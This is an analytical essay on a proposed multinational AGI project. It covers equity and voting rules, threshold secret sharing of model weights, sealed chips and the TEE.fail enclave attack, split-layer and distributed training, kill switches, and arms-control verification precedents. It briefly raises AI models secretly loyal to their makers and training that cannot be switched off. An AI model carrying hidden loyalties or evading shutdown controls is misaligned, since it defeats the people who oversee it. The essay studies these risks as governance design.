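The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets, and four countries that the chip supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Although Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, MacAskill would not include it as a founder, because he wants to improve the chances that China will take part. Taiwan could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei. Other countries and large companies could also buy in, and he would encourage China to do so.

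Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. To exceed it, a developer would need the project's approval and inspectors would have to verify that the new model could not automate much of AI research. At the slower of Belfield's two growth rates, the largest training runs passed this limit in about March 2026, so the rule would now bind the leading American companies. The European laboratory EFAI could keep training models, because the limit is about seven times its yearly computing allowance.

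Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they kept to the limit and did not attack its members. They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Members would also have the right to buy frontier chips, a right MacAskill does not list among the benefits for outsiders.

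The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks the lost time is worth it for a lead long enough to let the project stop for a few months at dangerous points. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If every investor paid the same price per share and the countries in good standing got their shares free, the United States would owe about $580 billion of that, and the other eight founders an average of $21 billion each.

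Half the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, nobody could decrypt the weights without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These two safeguards would give the allies custody as well as shares, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits them. The draft also requires the second half of the compute to be in "a Founding Member country or countries", which would allow all of it to be in the United States, since the United States is a founding member. This is presumably a slip in a rough draft, but the allies' negotiators would need to correct it.

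Suppose the United States held half the project's compute, the eight smaller founders split the rest equally, and the joint model took three months to train on all of it. If the United States left with the data and methods but not the weights, it could train a replacement on its half in six months. One of the smaller founders, with a sixteenth of the compute, would need four years. All eight together could also do it in six months, but only if they stayed united and could find the engineers. They might struggle to find them because the contractors would probably be American. The United States also has large private data centres outside the project, so its breakout time would be shorter than six months.

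Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would settle permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Waiting helped America's partners in the 1960s because they were catching up, but it could hurt partners in an AGI project, since a country that had used AGI for five years might no longer need Dutch machines or British researchers. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise in their Forethought history that the United States may be less willing to promise to accept a smaller role later if it expects its dominance to grow.

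### Counting the votes

Votes would be in proportion to equity:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

Countries in good standing would share the 10 per cent, half of it equally and half in proportion to population. Even India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get only about 0.9 of a percentage point, which is not enough on its own for a seat on the board, since that requires more than 1 per cent of the investment.

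Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. According to the draft treaty, these include choosing the contractor, constraining the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing weights, amending the treaty and enforcing it.

The United States could block any major decision, because everybody else has 48 per cent combined. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have 15 in total, so all nine together reach 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight had equal stakes, just under 1.9 points each, a single refusal would defeat a proposal that had no support from outside the founding group.

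But the United States could get the 14.7 points it needs elsewhere. Countries in good standing and later buyers could hold up to 33 points between them, and with fewer than half of those the United States could pass a major decision even if all eight allies objected. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would then need five allies, and any four founders could block a decision. This rule would give New Zealand a real say, but the draft treaty omits it, which leaves New Zealand with almost none.

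Companies complicate the sum, because they can buy shares but cannot vote. If a major decision needs two thirds of the voting shares, rather than of all shares, every point that a company buys makes the American vote weigh more:

| Equity bought by companies | Equity with votes | American share of the vote | Further points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 11.5% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 7.0 |
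| 23% | 77% | 67.5% | None |

The United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 points, and also once companies held 22 of them. MacAskill does not make clear whether the equity for non-members in good standing carries votes. He lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that it doesn't. In that case, the United States would reach two thirds once companies held only 12 points. Negotiators could fix this by adding one sentence to the treaty that restores the founders' rule.

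Even with that rule, the allies would have gaps in their protection. Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions, although the ability to pause is one of MacAskill's main reasons for having a joint project. The project would follow a safety policy that needs two-thirds approval, so the allies could write conditions for a pause into it, but the United States would decide everything the policy left open. Enforcement is on the list, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself, which is the kind of veto Baruch had tried to rule out in 1946. If the Americans broke the treaty, the allies would have to rely on withholding their parts of the key or using the kill switches.

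### Why the United States might agree

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan's core idea is to give allies influence over a few decisions and let the United States run everything else. In return, the United States would get money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill thinks leading American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project than a national one, particularly under a president they disliked.

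He also lists what other countries could threaten if these benefits were not enough. The chip countries could withhold their products or supply China instead. Any ally could forbid its citizens to work on American AI, close its market to American AI products, start a rival project, or buy up chips and offer them only to a joint project. Some countries could even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill admits that much of this is far outside present politics, but he expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe superintelligence is close and would leave them powerless. He also thinks threats in support of such modest demands might not need to be very credible.

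The threats still look weak. Most of the eight allies depend on the United States for their defence, which is why Leicht did not include Britain, Japan or South Korea among the first members of his own project. Intelsat does not show that threats work either. The Europeans considered a rival system, realised that they could not build one and negotiated for the best terms available. The United States had already committed to sharing because it wanted goodwill. But the Europeans improved their position by bargaining as a bloc, and MacAskill advises the allies to form a coalition before they approach Washington.

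He imagines two ways American leaders might see AI. If they think it is about as important as electricity, sharing the cost will be a large part of a joint project's appeal. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they will accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries' threats become more plausible. He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur. He therefore offers the proposal as a plan to have ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

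MacAskill calls the note work in progress, is sure that many of the details are wrong and does not plan to continue this line of research. He worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be, and he says the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. He also suspects that the United States would reject kill switches controlled by other countries. Each founder could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those, but the American half would then keep running if the other founders destroyed theirs.

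In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become "more hesitant" about whether such a project is desirable at all. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own software development only modestly, and also more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. Both changes weaken the case for the plan, since a slower and safer transition would give governments time to regulate private companies instead.

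### One project or several

In their Forethought paper on merging Western projects, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar worry about more than formal votes. Rival developers have the expertise to notice that a model is secretly loyal to its makers, and a reason to expose it. Developers also compete to sell their best models, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project would remove both checks and would probably work more closely with the American president than any of several companies could.

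They would rather regulate several projects. For example, a government could require the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. They also reject the argument that rising costs make a single project inevitable, because two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Their conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They estimate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at below 10 per cent. Someone who thought it was much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance to pause.

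The best reply comes from another of Hadshar's works, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), which considers what would happen if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. It argues that a project run by several democracies would then be safer than one run by a single government or company. Suppose any democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having a leader who would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If this required the leaders of four democracies to act together, the chance that all four would try would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

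That figure assumes that the four countries' politics are independent. Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out in a comment on the note that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own political opponents, so several democracies could go wrong together. A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only decisions that need four governments. The United States would make most of the project's decisions alone, and the risk for those would still be 20 per cent. Preventing an autocracy would therefore depend mostly on the founders' rule and the split key.

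Countries outside the group would have even less protection. When Forethought posted the plan on the forum LessWrong, one reader called it "a permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes". The reader mistakenly attributed to the Five Eyes the 67 per cent that belongs to all nine founders, but outsiders indeed could not outvote the nine. Another reader responded to the general worry about power that private development has the same problem. One company might pull far ahead, and a few American chief executives may well think more alike than nine heads of government.

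### Shares instead of a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares on the stock market to buyers all over the world, even rival governments. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Companies could give some shares many more votes than others and reserve those shares for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

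This would be much quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, because it is close to how AI companies already work, and private investors could provide most of the money. Influential shareholders would have a personal reason to resist if the American government tried to seize the company. Both the company and its host government could stop a dangerous model, while a government project has only one such check.

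In a later version of the paper, Bostrom uses the wartime bomb project as evidence against relying on agreements between states. The United States abandoned its promises to Britain once the bomb worked, and Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law. Property has stronger protection, because the American constitution requires the government to compensate owners for what it takes, and foreign owners can sue. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the property that Japanese Americans lost when the government interned them during the Second World War.

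But a partner may want something other than compensation. One of Bostrom's examples is the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States had guaranteed to the Sioux by treaty and seized in 1876–77. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Iran's loan to Eurodif was repaid, but the money was no substitute for uranium. Foreign shareholders in an AGI company could also be paid in full and still lose access to the model. The American export order of June 2026 cut off foreign users without taking away anyone's shares.

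Bostrom suggests adding data centres in several countries, or kill switches that require several governments to act together, which would bring back many of MacAskill's mechanisms. He also grants that an Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate, and that other countries would prefer not to have the United States tax their share of the profits. One critic on LessWrong objected that Bostrom's model would give huge fortunes to founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous by racing. Bostrom replied that governments could still tax those gains heavily, as long as they stopped short of confiscation.

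### How long would a monopoly last?

MacAskill thinks that most of the benefit of a joint project comes from having at least a short monopoly on AGI while stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make such a monopoly hard to keep. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of today's best open-weight models. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average gap of four months since January. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The true lead may be longer because these comparisons leave out companies' private models.

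The project's members could stop Amazon from releasing a more powerful successor to Ergo, but they could not stop Kimi's developer from releasing a more powerful model unless China joined. To join, China would have to give up its own frontier training for a minority stake, and the nine founders could always outvote it. If China refused and kept its present pace, a three-month pause in the project would eliminate the project's lead over China.

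The larger training runs MacAskill proposes are meant to solve this. Suppose capability depends mainly on compute, and the compute in outsiders' training runs grows 3.7-fold a year. A project that used three times the usual compute would gain about ten months, and one that used ten times as much would gain about 21. If outsiders' compute grew tenfold a year, the gains would be about six and twelve months. These gains would be useful, but outsiders could reduce them by distilling the project's models or finding better algorithms, and the members could lose the time to approvals as slow as ITER's.

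In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one of its authors replied that some spread of the technology might be good because it would reduce the concentration of power. That is a fair answer to Davidson and Hadshar, but a project with close competitors can't pause for long without risking being overtaken.

A three-month lead matters more the faster AI progresses. In MacAskill's example of an intelligence explosion, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At a steady rate, that is about an 18-fold gain every three months, so even a short lead could be decisive. The objection from open-weight models is strongest if AI improves more gradually, a possibility to which he now gives more weight.

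## Splitting model weights, keys and data centres

MacAskill's plan would encrypt the joint model so that six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt it. Mathematicians already know how to split a decryption key this way, but the model has to be decrypted while it is being trained or run, and the country hosting the computers can copy it then.

### Sharing a secret number

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum edition of his plan, MacAskill (2026) suggests using a form of threshold secret sharing that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing.

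The method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, whereas many lines can pass through a single point. In general, t points fix a curve whose equation (a polynomial) has powers of x up to t − 1. A computer makes the secret the constant term of such an equation, picks the other coefficients at random and gives each country one point on the curve.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so numbers wrap round to 0 at 17, as the hours on a clock do at 12. If the random coefficient is 3, the equation is f(x) = 5 + 3x. Country 1 gets f(1) = 8, country 2 gets f(2) = 11 and country 3 gets f(3) = 14. A fourth country would get f(4) = 17, which wraps round to 0.

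To recover the secret, two countries find the line through their points and read off its value at x = 0, which mathematicians call interpolation. Between countries 1 and 3 the line rises by 6 in two steps, so its slope is 3, and one step back from 8 gives 5. The general formula does this in one line:

f(0) = 8 × 3/(3 − 1) + 14 × 1/(1 − 3) = 12 − 7 = 5

Country 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share of 8 alone. A secret of 6 with a slope of 2 would give this share, and so would a secret of 9 with a slope of 16, because 9 + 16 = 25, which wraps round to 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so a faster computer would not help Country 1 find the secret.

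The basic method assumes that members are honest. If country 2 gives country 1 a false share of 12, country 1 calculates the wrong secret, 4, while country 2 uses its true share to find the real secret. Later versions prevent this by publishing a kind of fingerprint of each share in advance. The members also need to generate the secret jointly, since anyone who generated it alone would know it.

A project would probably encrypt the weights with a 32-byte key and split only the key, which is much easier than splitting the weights themselves. Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model among nine countries would produce nine terabytes of shares, and the members would have to bring six of those together every time they needed the weights. With a split key, the members can store the encrypted file wherever they like and split the key again in seconds when a new country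 joins. When a country leaves, the others also have to destroy their old shares, because the departing country's share would still work with any five of them.

### Six of nine

With nine founders and a threshold of six, many different groups could open the model or keep it shut:

| Group | Including the United States | Without the United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly six founders, enough to unlock | 56 | 28 | 84 |
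| Six or more founders | 93 | 37 | 130 |
| Exactly four founders, enough to block | 56 | 70 | 126 |

The United States would need five allies to unlock the model and three to stop others from unlocking it. The five English-speaking founders would be one country short of the threshold for unlocking it. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could block an unlocking by themselves.

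Any six allies could also open it against American wishes, even though the voting rules let the United States block any major decision alone. American negotiators would probably not accept that. The project could instead create twelve shares, give four to the United States and raise the threshold to nine. The United States would then need five allies to open it, and all eight allies together would be one share short.

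A threshold also protects against loss and theft. The founders could lose three shares to fires or coups and still open the model, but nobody could open it after a fourth loss. If each share had an independent 5 per cent risk of theft in a given year, the chance of a thief getting six would be about one in 870,000. At the same rate, the chance of at least one of three full copies being stolen would be 14 per cent.

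### The model has to be open to be used

These figures apply to a model in storage. To run it, chips need the unencrypted weights in memory. Suppose six founders send their shares to an American data centre for a day's work. The machines there rebuild the key, decrypt the weights and load them. Anyone who controls those machines can copy the weights, and a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. If the host makes a copy, it still has the weights after the six withdraw their shares the next day, so unlocking the model once can permanently end the protection.

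Training is an even bigger problem, because the weights are produced on the host's machines over several months. A host that meant to cheat could copy them before the founders encrypted anything. The dual-key missiles did not have this weakness, since launching one used it up.

Engineers have tried to fix this by sealing the machines, by computing on weights that stay split, and by giving each participant only some of the model's layers.

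### Sealed chips

Confidential computing is meant to hide a program and its data from the owner of the machine. The processor encrypts what it puts in memory, using keys that the owner never has. It also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Founders abroad could check this signature, called an attestation, and release their shares only to machines running the agreed program. The shares would travel encrypted and be combined inside the sealed machine, so the host's staff would never see the key or the weights.

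*Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, which the privacy technology non-profit OpenMined wrote for the Biden administration, describes a similar scheme for a company's model. The model could be used only if two of three bodies approved: the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee. OpenMined said the complete system did not yet exist but could be ready in two to three years.

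Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running on the same eight-chip machine with the protection on and off. The protected machine answered requests 1 to 3 per cent more slowly with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 per cent more slowly with badly configured software. The calculations themselves took almost the same time. Much of the avoidable delay came from communication between the ordinary processor and the AI chips. Each instruction took about 12 millionths of a second longer to send, and some software stopped to wait for results. Bundling the instructions and patching the software removed most of this delay.

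Training on the eight chips was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the chips constantly exchange data and all of it has to be encrypted. The same slowdown would add 10 to 14 days to a three-month run. But frontier training links thousands of such machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably wants the numbers to be low. Chrapek and Copik (2025), of the university ETH Zurich, found in *Confidential LLM Inference* a slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent when running models on older Nvidia chips, which suggests that the company's figures are about right.

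In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the seals using a cheap device placed between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. The attacker also has to control the operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated machines and showed that an attacker could use them to run AI workloads without any protection. A host with such a key could pass off an ordinary machine as a sealed one, and the other founders would send it their shares.

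Intel (2025) maintained that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. That protection may be enough for a bank renting servers from a cloud company it broadly trusts, but it doesn't help founders who are worried about the host, because the host keeps the machines in its own buildings and can take as long as it likes to attack them. Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from AMD's older Milan server chips with software alone.

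The attestations also depend on the manufacturers' own master keys, and Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American. The country best placed to seize the model would therefore have legal power over those companies. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest building a data centre that the parties verify together. Foreign inspectors on the site could make it harder to open a server unnoticed, but they could not stop a government willing to do it openly.

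### Computing on split weights

In secure multiparty computation, several computers each hold a share of every weight and do the arithmetic on the shares, without ever putting the weights together. Suppose a weight is 5 and two countries hold shares of 9 and 13, which add up to 22, or 5 after wrapping round at 17. To multiply the weight by 3 without either country seeing it, each country multiplies its own share by 3. One gets 27, which wraps to 10, and the other gets 39, which wraps to 5. The results add up to 15, which is 5 × 3.

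Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, and so is comparing them, because the computers have to exchange messages. A language model needs a huge number of these steps for each token, the word or part of a word that it produces next. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running models under cryptographic protection and projected what some of them would need for larger models:

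| Model size | Time per token, three parties | Time per token, two servers and a dealer |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 billion weights (published results) | 164 seconds | 23–38 seconds |
| 70 billion (projected) | About 27 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| 405 billion (projected) | About 2.6 hours | About 6 minutes |

An unprotected server produces a token from a 70-billion-weight model in tens of milliseconds. At 27 minutes a token, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. The three-party figures are also for a fast local network, and each exchange of messages would take longer between continents. The two-server figures exclude preparation. Before each token from the 70-billion-weight model, a dealer trusted by both sides would have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys, which take 20 minutes to send even over a fast local link.

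Progress is steady but far too slow. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made the two-server method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster. Getting from two minutes to a twentieth of a second would take about 19 successive 1.5-fold improvements. By default, *FuseFSS* also hides the user's question and treats the weights as public, which is the opposite of what the founders need.

Das and colleagues find that the largest model anyone has run under conventional protection of this kind had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. Leading models have more than a trillion. The method might be practical for handling keys, but it is currently far from practical for running a frontier model, and training one would be harder still.

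### A few layers each

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one before. The founders could give each country a block of layers to run on its own soil. Only the intermediate results would cross borders, and the model would stop working if any country withdrew. This would truly divide custody of the weights without relying on anyone's seals.

The main drawback is delay. Suppose the first third of the layers is in Virginia, the second in Amsterdam and the last in Tokyo. Each token has to go all the way round before work on the next one can start. The shortest route is about 26,000 kilometres, and light in glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the trip takes at least 0.13 seconds. Real cables take detours, so each token probably takes about a quarter of a second, including the calculations.

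At four tokens a second, a 500-token answer would take about two minutes, which many users would accept. An AI agent that had to produce a million tokens in sequence would need nearly three days, compared with about 14 hours at 20 tokens a second. The chips can work on other requests in the meantime, so they need not stand idle. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar speed of 6 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight model on Petals, a system that splits a model among computers across the internet.

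If each country holds one block, each has a veto, and a power cut in any of them stops the service. Giving three countries two of the three blocks each would let any two run the model, but any two could also leave the project with a complete copy. A six-of-nine version would be very awkward, because every group of five countries would have to lack a block that the other four all hold. There are 126 such groups, so engineers would have to cut the model into 126 blocks and give each block to four countries. Large models have only around a hundred layers, so some cuts would fall inside a layer, and each token would cross borders many more times.

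A country that left would have to replace the layers it did not hold. The closest evidence on how hard this is comes from Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research, who want strangers to be able to train a model together without any of them being able to extract it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) had already proposed that extracting a usable model should take at least as much compute as training one from scratch.

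The method keeps changing the blocks so that copies taken at different times do not work together. For example, a model might have two weights, 2 and 3, which it multiplies to get 6. If the owners multiply the first weight by 5 and divide the second by 5, the product is still 6. But a thief who has the new first weight, 10, and the old second weight, 3, gets 30. The real method does this with large random matrices. Changing the blocks every 30 seconds slows the model by about 3 per cent.

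Long and colleagues then tried to repair a one-billion-weight model made of mismatched layers by training it further. This took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to train the model from scratch to the same standard. If the joint run took three months on all the members' compute, a country with a third of that compute would need nine months to train the model from scratch, or a little over five months to repair it at 60 per cent of the compute.

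I suspect this overstates the protection. The experiment involved mismatched layers, whereas a departing country would have one intact block and none of the other layers. While the model was in service, the country running the first block would have seen all the data it passed on and every word that came back. It could have saved millions of these examples and could then use them to train substitutes for the missing layers. If this reduced the work to 10 per cent of a full training run, the country would need less than a month.

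Splitting by layers can also protect the model during training, because no site needs the whole model. Suppose a run processes 10 trillion tokens in 90 days and sends 16,000 two-byte numbers per token across each border, once in each direction. Each link would carry about 660 gigabits a second, a small fraction of a modern undersea cable's capacity. However, a cut cable could halt the run. Long and colleagues also tested their method only on small models, in simulations on a single machine, and they admit that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can examine them for safety problems.

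### Training at several sites

Google has developed a training method, DiLoCo, that needs much less traffic between distant sites but leaves a full copy of the model at every site. Each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes, an approach similar to the federated learning mentioned in the Oxford blueprint.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the sites no longer wait for one another. Each site exchanges the model with a central computer in 24 fragments, and that computer merges whatever has arrived. They simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The system spent 88 per cent of its capacity on useful work when divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58 per cent as a single group. The largest model they trained had 9 billion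 weights.

If a country left a joint project, the effect would be much the same as a hardware failure. The remaining countries would go on training, and the one that left could too, because it would have a nearly up-to-date copy of the model. Sending the model in fragments does not prevent this, since every site eventually receives all the fragments. The central computer also has a complete copy. Spreading the work over nine countries would therefore leave nine or ten parties able to run the model alone.

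*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. The sites training INTELLECT-1, one of these models, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that such methods could create a "no off-switch" problem. A nine-country project that used DiLoCo, one such method, would have a version of this problem, because one government could continue training after the other eight had agreed to stop. Sealed chips at each site would help as long as the seals held, but a thief could target whichever of the nine hosts was easiest to steal from.

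### Kill switches

If the founders cannot stop a host from copying the model, they might still be able to disable the host's machines. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan are mainly for the case where the United States takes full control of the data centres. He does not specify whether one leader could act alone.

Suppose any one of the nine leaders could trigger the switch alone, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of doing so through a mistake, a coup or a hacked account. The project would then have about a 9 per cent chance of losing its machines each year, and about 60 per cent over ten years. Requiring two leaders to act together would cut the yearly risk to about 0.3 per cent.

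But a higher threshold makes coercion easier. If any one of the eight allies could stop the American machines, the United States would have to pressure all eight to prevent a shutdown. If a shutdown took six allies, pressuring three would be enough, and most of the allies depend on the United States for their defence.

The host also controls the cables into the building, so it could easily block a kill switch that waits for a signal from abroad. Chips that need regular permits, as in Belfield's remote enforcement, would stop working if the permits stopped coming. With weekly permits, the host would have up to a week to copy the weights to chips that don't need permits. The United States has large private data centres outside the project, so a kill switch would do little there unless something else protected the weights.

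MacAskill credits the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden with the milder version of his plan, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips. If the United States owned half and the other eight had equal shares, the two versions would compare like this:

| Who acts | Any leader can destroy all the chips | Each founder can destroy only its own |
|---|---|---|
| One smaller founder | Nothing left | 94% left |
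| All eight smaller founders | Nothing left | The American half left |
| United States | Nothing left | The allied half left |

Under Finnveden's version, the allies could not stop an American takeover, but they could deny the United States half of the chips. The location of the chips would also matter. The Dutch government could destroy chips in the Netherlands by sending in a few people with hammers. It would need a remote mechanism to destroy chips it owned in Virginia, and American guards could interfere with that mechanism.

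Jointly held switches would be most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the host is about to disable that government's switch and take over the project. If the government waits, it may lose its only chance to act. It would have reason to destroy the chips now if it thought a takeover would be more than nine times as bad as destroying them for nothing. The mistake would be very expensive, since Leicht puts 3 million chips and their data centres at $275 billion or more, but a government that feared permanent subordination might accept the risk. The host could anticipate this and would want to disable the switches before the quarrel became serious, which would give the others a reason to act even sooner.

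A switch that only paused the chips for a few days would make mistakes much less damaging. Finnveden's version also reduces the pressure to strike first, because a country that acts too early mainly harms itself.

### The weakest holder

The founders would differ greatly in how well they could protect their parts from outsiders. How much this matters depends on the design:

| Arrangement | What an attacker has to break into |
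|---|---|
| Full copy in each of nine countries | The weakest country |
| Six-of-nine key, model in storage | The six weakest countries |
| Six-of-nine key, model running | One data centre, if its seals fail |
| Different layers in three countries | All three, at nearly the same time if the blocks keep changing |
| Kill switch that any leader can use | The weakest country, to destroy the chips |

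AI could make break-ins much cheaper. Suppose an AI agent could get into an ordinary office network for $200 in computing fees. If six founders kept their shares on networks like that, stealing all six would cost about $1,200.

Governments would presumably protect a key share better than an office protects its files. But Barry estimates that open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity, which suggests that many attackers could soon have any capability the best models have.

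The founders can keep the shares on devices with no network connection, which works well for a model they open twice a year. If the model has to restart every few days, officials in at least six countries will need their shares within reach at all times, and someone will be tempted to connect a device to a network. The founders might also buy the same equipment from the same suppliers, so one flaw could expose several shares at once. The one-in-870,000 estimate would then be far too low, because it was calculated for independent thefts.

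*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. In a joint project, each founder would rely on eight other governments for that help. It would have good reason to ask for proof that their security worked, but few intelligence agencies would be happy to provide it.

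## How rival countries could check each other's part

If the United States and China each held part of an AI project, each would want evidence that the other was using its part as agreed, had kept no secret copy of the model, and was not running a second project elsewhere. Inspectors can check how a partner uses its part by visiting known sites. A secret copy or a second project could be anywhere in the country, so no single visit can rule it out.

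### What American and Soviet inspectors counted

The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, and for decades they mostly avoided agreements that needed intrusive checks. In 1963 they were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air but could not always tell a small underground blast from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept three at most. As War on the Rocks points out, the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that required such inspections. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

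The arms treaties of the 1970s relied on satellites, which can count missile silos but can't see how many warheads a missile carries. Negotiators solved this with counting rules. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if it actually carried fewer. An AI treaty could similarly count every chip as though it were used for training all the time. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s running for a year would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even if they had only been used to answer customers' questions. This would be unfair to honest operators, but inspectors would not need to look inside the computers.

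The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. But the factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that was still legal and had a very similar first stage. To check that the factory was not still making SS-20s, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside it for 13 years. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile stage, X-rayed some of the missile canisters and had a few opened each year. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Utah in the same way.

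Monitoring the gate at the Votkinsk missile factory worked well for that factory. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and left the treaty in 2019. A different manufacturer had developed the missile after the treaty's inspections ended, so even permanent monitoring at Votkinsk would not have caught it.

Sometimes the two sides could not agree on how to measure. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because American officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately. They preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which reveal less about the bomb. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two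 countries tried both methods on one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, with each side's scientists working at the other's test site. Two years later, they agreed on new rules for measuring tests, and the treaty took effect in December 1990.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. A bomber counted as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with an identifying number and location for each, and reported when they moved. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, they chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. The list made a small number of visits useful, because any missile not on it was a violation.

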